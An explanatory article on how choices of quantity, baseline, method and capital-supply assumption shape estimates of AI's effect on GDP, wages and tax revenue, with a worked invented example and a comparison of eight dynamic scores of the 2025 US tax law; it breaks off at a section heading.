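# How modelling choices drive estimates of AI's effect on the economy and public finances

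## What an estimate of AI's economic impact measures

An estimate of the economic impact of artificial intelligence (AI) compares an economy that uses AI with the same economy, at the same date, without it. It may measure the difference in output, productivity, wages or the government's budget. Nobody can observe the economy without AI, so every estimate depends on a model, and results vary widely between models.

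The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom of the range. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) put the gain in US total factor productivity, a measure of efficiency, at no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gave his figure as roughly 0.55%. The "extreme" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, is far higher, with US output growing by 15.4% a year by 2030. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collected nine studies and reported that AI could raise output by anything from 1% to more than 45%.

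This spread partly reflects real disagreement about AI, but it also comes from comparing different quantities. The figure of 45% appears twice in the Council's list, with different meanings. Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) estimate that AI raises the level of US output by 20 to 45% after ten years. In Hanson (2001), 45% is annual growth in a world where machines can do all human work. After ten years, the first economy is at most 1.45 times the size it would otherwise have had, while the second is about 41 times its starting size. The Council notes the difference under its table, but the range in its text combines the two.

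### Output, productivity and income

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines gross domestic product (GDP) in its glossary as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. This equals the value of everything that firms and government produce, minus the goods and services they use up in production, so economists also call it value added.

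Productivity has two common meanings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour productivity as output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software and the like). If a firm gives each worker a second machine and each worker then produces more per hour, labour productivity rises, but TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra machines account for. Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they measure its growth as the output growth left after subtracting the contribution of measured inputs. That remainder includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology.

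Commentators often say "productivity" without specifying whether they mean total factor productivity (TFP) or labour productivity, as Acemoglu points out in a footnote. In *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD study, Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Both ranges come from the same model, but someone who saw them in separate newspaper articles could mistake them for conflicting estimates.

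A gain in TFP normally leads to a larger gain in GDP, because more efficient production makes investment more profitable and firms add capital. The standard approximation, which goes back to Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, is

growth in GDP ≈ growth in TFP + (capital share × growth in capital) + (labour share × growth in labour).

In the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP is 0.7% higher and the capital stock 2.3% larger in 2030 than they would be without AI. Capital receives about 40% of income, so the added capital raises GDP by about 0.9% (0.4 × 2.3). Employment hardly changes, so adding the 0.7% from TFP gives the 1.6% GDP gain they report. More than half of that gain comes from the added capital.

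Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also convert a productivity gain into a GDP gain, but over a longer period. They assume that AI adds half a percentage point a year to TFP growth in US private business outside farming. That sector makes up about three quarters of the economy, so the direct addition to GDP growth is 0.38 points a year, or a little under 4% after a decade. Extra investment and other adjustments bring the total to about 5% after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty. The difference between the TFP and GDP gains is smaller in absolute terms in Acemoglu's estimate, where a TFP gain of at most 0.66% becomes a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16%. Acemoglu warns that the extra investment comes out of consumption, so the part of the GDP gain that exceeds the TFP gain does not make people better off.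 The same warning applies to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's figures.

National income is a third quantity, and it can rise by less than GDP for two reasons. The first is that the Bureau of Economic Analysis subtracts the capital that wears out during the year when it calculates national income, but not when it calculates GDP. The second is that national income depends on who owns the capital. Gross national product includes net income received from the rest of the world, while GDP leaves it out (Government Accountability Office, 2005). If a foreign company opens a data centre that adds $100 million a year to a country's GDP, but $30 million of that replaces ageing equipment and $40 million goes to the owners abroad, national income rises by only $30 million. For a country that imports most of its AI capital, GDP may therefore be a poor guide to what residents gain.

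### The labour share, the deficit and the debt

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. The labour share can fall while total pay holds steady. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, but GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI, and the whole gain goes to the owners of capital.

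This matters for public budgets because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. The usual measure of the budget effect is the primary deficit, which is government spending minus revenue, excluding interest on the debt. Economists generally express it as a percentage of GDP, so the result depends on the growth of output as well as on the budget itself. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the 27 countries of the European Union and found that automation could raise output by 12% and still widen the primary deficit by nearly one percentage point of value added. In their model, tax receipts rise in euros but by less than the economy grows, while spending on public services keeps pace with the economy. By contrast, in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) found that a very large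 productivity gain could cut US deficits by about five points of GDP by 2036, although they expect other effects of AI to offset more than half of that.

Debt as a share of GDP is everything the government has borrowed and not yet repaid, divided by one year's output. The ratio can therefore improve when output rises, even if the budget does not change. US federal debt held by the public is about 101% of GDP in 2026. If GDP were 5% larger and the debt the same, the ratio would be about 96%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, expects the ratio to reach 175% in three decades. Dynan and colleagues note that faster growth generally raises the government's borrowing rates, so higher interest costs offset part of any improvement in the primary deficit, which excludes interest.

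### Levels and growth rates

The level of an economy is its size at a given date, and its growth rate is how fast that size changes. The average annual growth rate over a period is the final size divided by the starting size, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year. One that grows tenfold in the same time grows by 16.6% a year.

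In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the implied growth rate. They think most people who did this would arrive at far lower growth than the figures in circulation, such as the 10 to 15% a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned. They consider 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years, and say even that would be massive.

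Confusing a ten-year total with an annual growth rate can badly distort a comparison. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, puts a "25-fold" gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% (a figure from an earlier draft) and the 18% growth in one of Korinek's scenarios. But 0.71% is the total gain over ten years, while 18% is the growth in one year. Ten years of 18% growth would make an economy more than five times as large, a gain of over 400%, which is hundreds of times Acemoglu's figure. The two figures also measure different things, since Acemoglu's is for TFP and Korinek's is for GDP.

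Even a correctly labelled growth rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers. The 15.4% rate in Korinek and colleagues' scenario is for the twelve months to the start of 2030. GDP in that scenario is 40% higher in 2030 than in mid-2026, an average of about 10% a year. A high rate may also be temporary. If a technology raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, growth speeds up while firms adopt it and then returns to its earlier pace. Santaniello and Moroz (2026), of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, describe this pattern in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*. They expect generative AI to raise US productivity by about 3.5% over a decade and 4.5% in the long run, so most of the gain arrives in the first ten years.

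Restated as extra growth per year, the headline figures compare as follows.

| Estimate | Quantity | As published | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | at most 0.66% over 10 years | under 0.07 points |
| Santaniello and Moroz | US productivity | 3.5% over 10 years | 0.3 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, in the Council of Economic Advisers' list | US GDP | 20–45% over 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points |
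| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | US GDP | 15.4% growth in the year to 2030 | 13.4 points in that year |
| Hanson, in the Council of Economic Advisers' list | world GDP | 45% growth a year | about 43 points, if growth is otherwise 2% |

### Baselines, scenarios and forecasts

The baseline, or counterfactual, is the path an economy would follow without the change under study. "GDP 32% higher" in the extreme scenario means 32% above this path, which itself rises. With 2024 set at 100, Korinek and colleagues put US GDP in 2030 at 112.7 without AI and 149.3 in the extreme scenario. The second number is 32% above the first and 49% above the 2024 level. A headline that used the 49% figure would overstate AI's effect, because that figure includes growth expected without AI.

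Baselines differ, and some already include AI. The CBO's projections include 0.1 percentage points a year of extra TFP growth from AI over the coming decade. Adding a complete estimate of AI's impact to those projections would count part of it twice, so Dynan and colleagues define their scenarios as effects on top of the CBO's amount. Santaniello and Moroz use their central forecast, which includes AI, as the baseline. In their "AI Disappointment" scenario, the world economy grows about 2.2% a year in the 2030s, compared with 2.4% in the baseline. That gap measures the effect of AI falling short of their expectations, and doesn't show how fast the world economy would grow without AI.

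A forecast describes what its author expects to happen, while a scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, which its author may consider unlikely. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them, as do Dynan and colleagues. The 15.4% and Acemoglu's 0.66% are therefore not competing forecasts. Acemoglu does offer a prediction, with an upper bound. Moll and Imas decline to make a forecast, but they have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

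### Three ways to calculate

An accounting estimate multiplies an assumed change by fixed shares or tax rates. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, reports that individual and payroll taxes supplied 84% of US federal revenue in 2024. If AI shrank the income on which people pay those taxes by 10%, and nothing else changed, federal revenue would fall by 8.4%. This calculation is easy to check, but it holds prices, other people's wages, hiring and total output fixed, and it leaves out the profits of firms that saved on wages. Price and Suresh go beyond this kind of estimate by also considering what displaced workers do next and whether AI's owners can charge high prices.

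A partial-equilibrium estimate lets one market respond to AI and holds the rest of the economy fixed, including the general wage level and customers' incomes. Suppose AI halves the cost of translating a document. Translation agencies cut their prices, customers order translations they would previously have gone without, and the agencies need people to check the additional work. This extra output may save some or all of the jobs that automation removed. Ignoring effects on the rest of the economy does little harm when the industry is small, but is a serious omission when the same thing happens in law, accounting, software and customer service at once, because displaced workers then compete for jobs elsewhere and change what those jobs pay.

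In a general-equilibrium estimate, wages, prices, capital and output in all markets adjust together until they are consistent with one another. Each model still fixes a good deal by assumption. In the main version of their model, Bastani and colleagues let workers move between private firms and public services until a single wage clears the labour market. But they fix the size of the workforce, rule out unemployment, keep tax rates unchanged, take the pace of automation as given, and let firms rent any amount of capital at a constant world price. When they fix the amount of capital instead, automation lowers wages rather than raising them.

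Models that let quantities respond need a number for how strongly they respond. The most important is the substitution elasticity, the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two things when their relative price changes by 1%. If milk becomes 10% cheaper relative to coffee and a household puts 3% more milk in each cup, the elasticity is about 0.3. When the elasticity is below one, as it is here, the two things are complements, and the household buys slightly more milk but spends less on it. Two brands of the same coffee are substitutes, with an elasticity above one, so a price cut draws in enough buyers to raise spending on the cheaper brand.

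The same arithmetic limits AI's effect on the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. At that value, if the tasks that AI performs become half as expensive relative to the others, the economy uses about 41% more of them relative to the others, and relative spending on them falls by about 29%. As AI makes its tasks cheaper, further savings apply to a smaller part of the economy, and the overall effect depends more on work that people still do. Bastani and colleagues also rely on an elasticity below one, but between public services and private consumption, so the share of spending on nursing and teaching rises as they become relatively more expensive. Economists have not settled on a value for the elasticity between tasks, and Korinek and colleagues cite estimates both below and above one.

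## One automation shock calculated three ways

A small invented economy shows how much the choice of method matters. Workers do tasks worth 60 and machines do tasks worth 40, so total income is 100. The government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 18 from workers and 6 from the owners of capital, or 24 in all. AI then lets machines take over tasks worth 2 from workers, at 30% lower cost. Tax rates and the number of workers stay the same throughout.

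### Fixed shares and tax rates

The accounting estimate starts from the 2 of lost wages. If that income disappears, the government loses the 30% tax on it, or 0.6. But the tasks still get done, and the income may go to the owners of the machines that do them. If the full 2 becomes capital income, the government loses 0.6 in labour tax but collects 0.3 in capital tax, for a net loss of 0.3. The assumption about where the income goes halves the estimated loss, even with no change in prices or wage rates.

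The machines do the work for 1.4, which saves 0.6, and neither version accounts for that saving properly. The 0.3 version treats it as profit that firms keep, although competition would normally force them to pass it on to customers.

### One industry with fixed wages

The partial-equilibrium estimate takes the 100 to be the yearly sales of one industry, too small to affect the general level of wages. The calculation uses the simplest rule for how firms divide their spending among tasks, Cobb-Douglas (a substitution elasticity of one), under which each task keeps the same share of total cost whatever its price. The industry's work consists of 100 such tasks, of which machines did 40 and now do 42. The cost of the product is the geometric average of the task costs, so a 30% saving on 2 tasks in 100 multiplies it by 0.7^0.02, or 0.993, and the price falls by 0.7%.

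Lower prices lead customers to buy more, and accounting leaves out this output expansion. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy 1.4% more and sales rise to 100.7. Labour receives 58% of that, or 58.4, and capital receives 42.3. Revenue is 0.30 × 58.4 + 0.15 × 42.3 = 23.87, a loss of 0.13.

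| Demand elasticity | Industry sales | Wage bill | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6 | 57.8 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 58.0 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 100.7 | 58.4 | −0.13 |
| 2.76 | 101.3 | 58.7 | 0 |
| 5.75 | 103.4 | 60.0 | +0.52 |

The wage bill, and with it employment, recovers fully only at an elasticity of about 5.8. This break-even value is so high because the industry needs 4% less labour for each unit it sells, while customers see a price cut of only 0.7%. The exact formula is

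break-even elasticity = 1 + ln(60/58) ÷ [0.02 × ln(1/0.7)] = 5.75.

The break-even elasticity falls as the cost saving grows. It would be about 2.1 if machines did the two tasks 80% more cheaply than workers, and about 17 if they saved only 10%. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) call technologies that save this little "so-so" because they are good enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to raise productivity by much. They argue that so-so technologies threaten workers more than brilliant ones do.

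*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) puts the break-even elasticity at 1. In its model, technology makes each worker more productive and labour is the only cost, so the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per unit. Its historical data fit that rule fairly well. Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Later, as people met most of their needs for cloth, the elasticity fell below 1. US mills making broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Whether 1 or 5.8 is the right threshold for AI therefore depends on whether it helps workers do their tasks or takes over those tasks.

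The industry calculation also understates the loss of tax revenue. With an elasticity of 2, customers spend 0.7 more on this industry and, if their incomes have not changed, 0.7 less on others. Those industries then pay about 0.17 less tax, if they face the same average rate of 24%, which brings the loss for the whole economy back to 0.30. Restrepo (2023) argues in *Automation*, a survey of the field, that demand elasticities determine how much business moves between firms and industries, and that it is a mistake to treat them as the key to automation's effect on the whole economy.

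### All markets together

In a general-equilibrium estimate the 100 is the output of the whole economy, and displaced workers have to find work in the tasks that remain. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model does this with very few ingredients. A share I of all tasks can go to machines, which here means I = 0.40 before the shock and 0.42 after it. Renting one unit of capital costs R, and that unit performs A_K units of a task, so a machine does a task for R/A_K. A worker does it for the wage, W. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, the cost of a unit of output is (R/A_K)^I × W^(1−I). Measure everything in units of output, so that its price is 1, and competition makes this cost equal to 1 as well. Solving for the wage gives

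W = (A_K/R)^(I/(1−I)).

Initially, a machine does a task for 70% of the wage. Putting that into the formula gives R/A_K = 0.807 and W = 1.153. AI's effect on the wage then depends on capital supply, meaning how much new capital becomes available, and at what return, when firms want more of it.

Suppose first that firms can rent as much capital as they like at an unchanged return. R/A_K stays at 0.807, I rises to 0.42, and the formula gives a wage of 1.168, 1.2% higher than before. The wage bill rises from 60 to 60.7. Workers now do 58% of tasks and therefore receive 58% of income, so output is 60.7/0.58 = 104.7. Revenue is 0.30 × 60.7 + 0.15 × 44.0 = 24.8, a gain of 0.8.

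The whole 0.7% saving goes to workers because owners of capital receive the same return on each machine as before. Workers account for 58% of cost, so wages rise by 1.2% (0.7/0.58). In Restrepo's general version, automation always raises the average wage if there is competition, constant returns to scale and fully elastic capital.

Suppose the stock of machines cannot grow. Output is (A_K K/I)^I × (L/(1−I))^(1−I), where K is capital and L is labour. It rises by 0.6%, the net of three effects. The two tasks that move to machines are done in larger quantity, which adds 0.71%. Machines have to cover 42 tasks instead of 40, which subtracts 2.05%. Workers cover 58 instead of 60, which adds 1.97%. Labour receives 58% of 100.6, or 58.4, down from 60. The wage therefore falls by 2.7%, while the return on capital rises by 5.7%. Revenue falls by 0.15.

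| Calculation | Output | Labour income | Capital income | Revenue | Revenue as % of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24.00 | 24.0 |
| Accounting, lost wages vanish | 98 | 58 | 40 | 23.40 | 23.9 |
| Accounting, lost wages become capital income | 100 | 58 | 42 | 23.70 | 23.7 |
| One industry, demand elasticity 2 | 100.7 | 58.4 | 42.3 | 23.87 | 23.7 |
| Whole economy, capital stock fixed | 100.6 | 58.4 | 42.3 | 23.85 | 23.7 |
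| Whole economy, return on capital fixed | 104.7 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 24.82 | 23.7 |

The industry estimate and the fixed-capital estimate are almost the same size but describe different outcomes. In the industry, the wage does not change and about 2.6% of the workers lose their jobs. In the economy with fixed capital, everyone keeps a job but takes a 2.7% pay cut, including people whose tasks no machine can do. That cut is a wage spillover, which a method that holds wages fixed cannot produce.

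The two general-equilibrium rows differ only in their assumptions about capital supply, so capital supply alone determines the sign of the revenue effect. Revenue breaks even once the capital stock has grown by 1.5%, but wages break even only at 6.8%. If the return on capital stayed the same, firms would want 10% more capital. Bastani and colleagues use the same equations with a larger shock for the European Union and find that wages rise by 2.8% if capital is freely available and fall by 9 to 10% if it is not.

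Fixed capital can be read as the short run and freely available capital as the long run. Automation itself moves the economy from the first towards the second, because it raises the return on capital and so attracts investment. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) treats the wage as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. The faster automation is, the larger the share of output a country must invest to keep wages from falling. A forecast of one large jump in AI capability therefore implies lower wages in the years just after the jump than a forecast of the same total change spread over a generation. The assumption of an unchanged return is easier to defend for one small country than for the world, since many countries automating at once would compete for the same chips and power stations and could drive the return up everywhere.

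### Revenue in money and revenue as a share of output

Revenue as a share of output, shown in the last column of the table, barely changes. Once capital does 42% of tasks, the government collects 0.30 × 58 + 0.15 × 42 = 23.7% of output, whether output has risen by 0.6% or 4.7%. The simple accounting calculation therefore gives the right share but the wrong amount of revenue. With freely available capital, revenue is 0.8 higher in money than before the shock but 0.3 points lower as a share of output.

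The effect on the budget depends on spending. If the government still spends 24, as it did before, it has a surplus of 0.8. If its spending keeps pace with output, it spends 25.1 and has a deficit of 0.3. The larger deficit in the European model of Bastani and colleagues arises in the same way.

The ratio falls because the labour share falls, as it always does under Cobb-Douglas when tasks are automated. With a substitution elasticity between tasks of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, the results for freely available capital change only a little. Output rises by 4.0%, wages by 1.1% and revenue by 0.7, and the ratio is still about 23.7%. The assumption about what AI does matters more. If AI instead improved the machines in the 40 tasks they already did, by enough to raise output 0.7% with no new capital, wages and capital income would both rise by 0.7% and revenue by 0.17, and the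 ratio would stay at 24.0%. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that a technology of this kind always raises wages, and they consider that a reason not to model automation that way.

In other models, the results depend largely on how easily AI can replace a worker. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) combines labour and AI capital with a substitution elasticity that the modeller chooses, and AI raises wages as long as the elasticity is below about 3. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a 1% fall in the price of imported AI for a Latin American economy. Formal employment expands if AI and formal workers are complements, but if they are substitutes, demand for formal workers weakens and more people work informally.

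New tasks for people would also change the answer. If AI created enough of them to replace one of the two tasks people lost, capital's share would settle at 41% and revenue at 23.85% of output. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades partly to slower creation of such tasks, along with faster displacement of workers by automation and slower productivity growth.

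### Who owns the added capital

When capital is freely available, output rises by 4.7, of which workers receive 0.7 and the owners of capital 4.0. The owners earn no more per machine than before, and receive the 4.0 because there are 10% more machines. How much the 4.0 is worth to the country depends on who supplied the additional machines.

If foreign investors did, residents' income rises only by the 0.7 that goes to workers. Revenue still rises by 0.8 if the government can tax the investors on what they earn in the country. If it can tax capital income only when residents earn it, revenue rises by 0.2.

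If residents own the new machines, they first have to give up consumption to buy them. Bastani and colleagues put the yearly return on capital in the EU, before depreciation, at 15.8% of its value. At that rate, capital that earns 40 is worth about 253, so 10% more of it costs about 25, or a quarter of a year's output. Depreciation then offsets part of the 4.0 that the new machines earn each year, possibly a large part if they are chips with short lives.

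### Evidence on output expansion

Studies of individual firms make output expansion look strong. Restrepo's survey reports that value added rose by 20% and employment by 10% at French manufacturers that adopted robots, with similar results in Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands. The adopting firms' labour share fell, as the task model predicts. But some of their new business came from competitors, so adding up such firms would overstate the jobs gained, which is also the problem with the one-industry calculation.

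The results for whole industries are less favourable. In the US data that Restrepo summarises, an industry that went from no robots to 10 per thousand workers raised its value added by 12.5% and cut its employment by 6.25%. In an earlier period, computer-controlled machine tools raised output by 24% and reduced employment by 4%, although the employment estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. In both cases, the growth in output did not make up for the lost tasks.

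The evidence for AI is thinner. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of online freelance markets in which demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50%. If customers ordered more text and translation overall, they did not order enough of it from people to make up for the work lost to AI. These markets may be unusual, since a client can drop a freelancer overnight and most work isn't sold that way.

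Timing makes output expansion hard to see in payroll figures. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an economy in which firms take time to expand and new products take time to reach customers. In the model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of a percent, and hours recover after about seven years. US data up to early 2026 show no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs it created or destroyed. Esposito and Zhang note that their model predicts this, but that the data would look the same if there were no effect at all.

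### Evidence on wage spillovers

Automation clearly lowers the pay of the people it displaces, compared with others. Restrepo's survey describes a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo of 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, in which a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation had a 15% fall in wages relative to the rest. Comparing groups cannot show how automation affected the general wage level, so the study estimates that with a model, which gives an increase of 6% over the whole period.

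*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) explains the pattern with the same two forces as the invented economy, but with many occupations. Higher output raises demand for all occupations equally, while displacement falls on some. How widely the loss is shared depends on how easily displaced workers can change occupations. If they can move easily, they push down pay in the jobs they move to and everybody's wage changes by a similar amount, but if they can't, they bear the loss themselves. The invented economy has one kind of worker and one wage, so it assumes perfect mobility.

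Estimates of how robots affect wages and employment depend on the area studied. In the US, one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages in the affected area by 0.8% relative to other areas, and the share of people in work by 0.4 percentage points. The national estimates from the same research, which include the gains other areas receive through trade, are about half as large, at 0.42% and 0.2 points. Montes-Rojas and colleagues quote these national figures. In Germany, each robot also eliminated about two manufacturing jobs in its region, but total employment in the region did not fall because young people found work in business services instead.

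Very few studies measure the effect on tax revenue directly. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2022) covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Before 2008, countries where robots spread faster collected less tax, and both labour and capital income fell. Over the same period, the spread of computers and communications equipment raised wages and shifted tax revenue from capital towards labour, but had no effect on the total. After 2008 neither technology had any measurable effect on tax revenue. The financial crisis makes the later period hard to interpret, and a panel of 19 countries cannot reliably isolate an effect as small as the 0.3 points in the invented economy. But the robot result is a reason not to assume that capital is freely available, since revenue should then have risen.

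## The 2025 US tax law: one bill, eight dynamic estimates

Economists were arguing about whether the official cost of a tax cut should include the growth it might cause long before anyone tried to estimate AI's effect on public budgets. In 2025, eight groups estimated how the economic effects of one US tax bill would change its cost over ten years. The Council of Economic Advisers expected those effects to reduce the cost by about $2.2 trillion, while the Budget Lab at Yale University expected them to increase it by $861 billion.

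### Conventional and dynamic scores

Congress normally judges a tax bill by its conventional score. This score accounts for changes in taxpayers' behaviour, such as selling shares before a tax rise takes effect, but holds the size of the economy fixed. CBO's conventional scores also leave out the interest on any borrowing to pay for the bill (CBO, 2026). A dynamic score adds the bill's effects on output and interest rates, then recalculates revenue, spending and interest costs for the changed economy.

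The case for dynamic scoring is that it shows how much each tax cut would raise GDP. Conventional scores show only what each cut costs, because they hold the size of the economy fixed. In *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies*, Watson, Li and colleagues estimated the long-run effect of each part of the 2025 law for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes on investment. They found that letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately raises GDP by 0.6%, while a permanently larger standard deduction doesn't raise it at all.

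Opponents reply that the growth effects are small and uncertain, so the result depends on the choice of model, and that the party that wrote the bill will pressure whoever makes that choice. CBO faced such pressure after it published its dynamic estimate of the 2025 law. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, objected to its "confoundingly low assumptions for economic growth", according to the Washington Examiner's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act will add $4.7 trillion to deficits*.

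The House of Representatives' rules on estimating the economic effects of bills have changed with control of the chamber. From 2003 the House required the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which estimates the revenue effects of tax bills for Congress, to publish an economic analysis alongside its conventional score. In 2015 a Republican majority required both JCT and CBO to include economic effects in the official score of any major bill, where practicable. Democrats dropped that requirement in 2019 and Republicans restored it in 2023. Including economic effects raised the estimated cost of the House version of the 2025 bill from $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion, according to the CBO text that Claremont McKenna College reproduces. Supporters of the requirement had generally expected it to make tax cuts look cheaper.

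### What happened after the 2017 tax law

The 2025 law mostly extends the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, which cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and lowered individual income taxes until the end of 2025. In 2017 the Council of Economic Advisers predicted that the act would raise GDP by 2 to 4% in the long run. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026), a chapter by the Council, presents the record since then as proof that the Council's methods work. GDP grew faster than CBO had forecast in January 2017. Federal revenue in 2024 was 17.1% of GDP, the same share as in 2017, and after inflation it was as high as CBO had projected without the tax cut.

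These comparisons attribute everything that happened after the law to the law itself. The revenue figures span a pandemic, trillions of dollars of emergency spending and the highest inflation in forty years. Gale and Pomerleau point out in *Don’t Expect Much Growth From The One Big, Beautiful Bill* that other policies also raised growth at the time, and that output grew at about the same pace in the eight quarters after the law as in the eight before it. Growth in median real earnings rose by only 0.09 percentage points. Studies that try to isolate the law's effect find that it raised corporate investment, but by too little to support the Council's claims. The law's effects are still unsettled after nearly nine years of data.

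### The eight estimates

The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA) in May 2025, the Senate rewrote parts of it, and President Trump signed it on 4 July. It makes most of the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent, adds temporary ones for tips and overtime pay, and cuts spending on food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, collects the estimates. They come from the Council, CBO, JCT, Yale, the Tax Foundation, the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, the Tax Policy Center in Washington, and Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Amounts are in billions of dollars for 2025 to 2034.

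| Estimate | What it covers | Cost before feedback | Economic feedback | Includes higher interest costs | GDP in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | House bill | 2,677 | adds 861 | yes | −0.1% |
| CBO | House bill | 2,967 | adds 432 | yes | +0.4% |
| Penn Wharton | House bill | 2,695 | adds 411 | no | +0.4% |
| JCT | House committee's tax provisions | 3,819 | saves 103 | no | +0.2% (2030–34) |
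| Tax Policy Center | House tax provisions | 3,798 | saves 214 | no | +0.4% |
| AEI (Pomerleau) | House bill | 2,416 | saves 356 | no | +0.4% (2035) |
| Tax Foundation | Senate tax provisions | 4,695 | saves 905 | no | +1.2% (long run) |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Senate tax provisions | about 4,200 | saves 2,100–2,300 | no | +2.4 to 2.7% |

Differences between versions of the bill explain little of the spread in the ten-year estimates. The House bill ended the immediate deductions for equipment and research after 2029, and the Senate made them permanent. As a result, the Tax Foundation's estimate of the long-run increase in GDP rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, but its estimate of ten-year feedback rose only from $895 billion to $905 billion, according to McBride in *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*. Penn Wharton estimated that feedback would add $411 billion to the cost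 of the House bill and $420 billion to the cost of the enacted law.

### Interest on the whole debt

CBO's estimate of the House bill's economic feedback can be a saving or a cost, depending on how much interest it includes. According to CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*, economic effects add $124 billion to revenue and $39 billion to spending other than interest, which reduces the primary deficit by $85 billion. Higher interest rates add $441 billion to the cost of debt the government would have had anyway, and extra debt service on the bill's own borrowing adds another $76 billion. The feedback is therefore a saving of $85 billion before interest, a cost of $356 billion once the effect of higher rates is included, and a cost of $432 billion with the extra debt service as well. The official figure is the $356 billion cost, because House rules count the $441 billion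 but not the $76 billion.

The interest cost is large because a higher rate eventually applies to all federal debt, as the government replaces old bonds with new ones. CBO expected the House bill to raise the rate on ten-year Treasury bonds by 0.14 percentage points on average. On the present debt of about $32 trillion, that would add roughly $45 billion a year in interest once the government has refinanced all of it. Economic growth would have to bring in that much extra revenue to offset the added interest.

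Yale's $861 billion is almost entirely interest. McBride notes that Yale found no effect on primary deficits over the ten years, and CRFB's *How Much Would OBBBA Pay For Itself?* reports that Yale projected a ten-year rate 0.30 points higher by 2034, about twice CBO's average increase. Without interest, Yale's feedback is about zero and CBO's is a saving of $85 billion, close to JCT's $103 billion. *House's One Big Beautiful Bill Modestly Boosts Short-Term Growth, Hurts Long-Term Outlook*, by Page at the Tax Policy Center, likewise finds that higher debt service would exceed the $214 billion gained from growth. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether the bill partly pays for itself therefore comes from differences in what each group counted.

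### Crowding out

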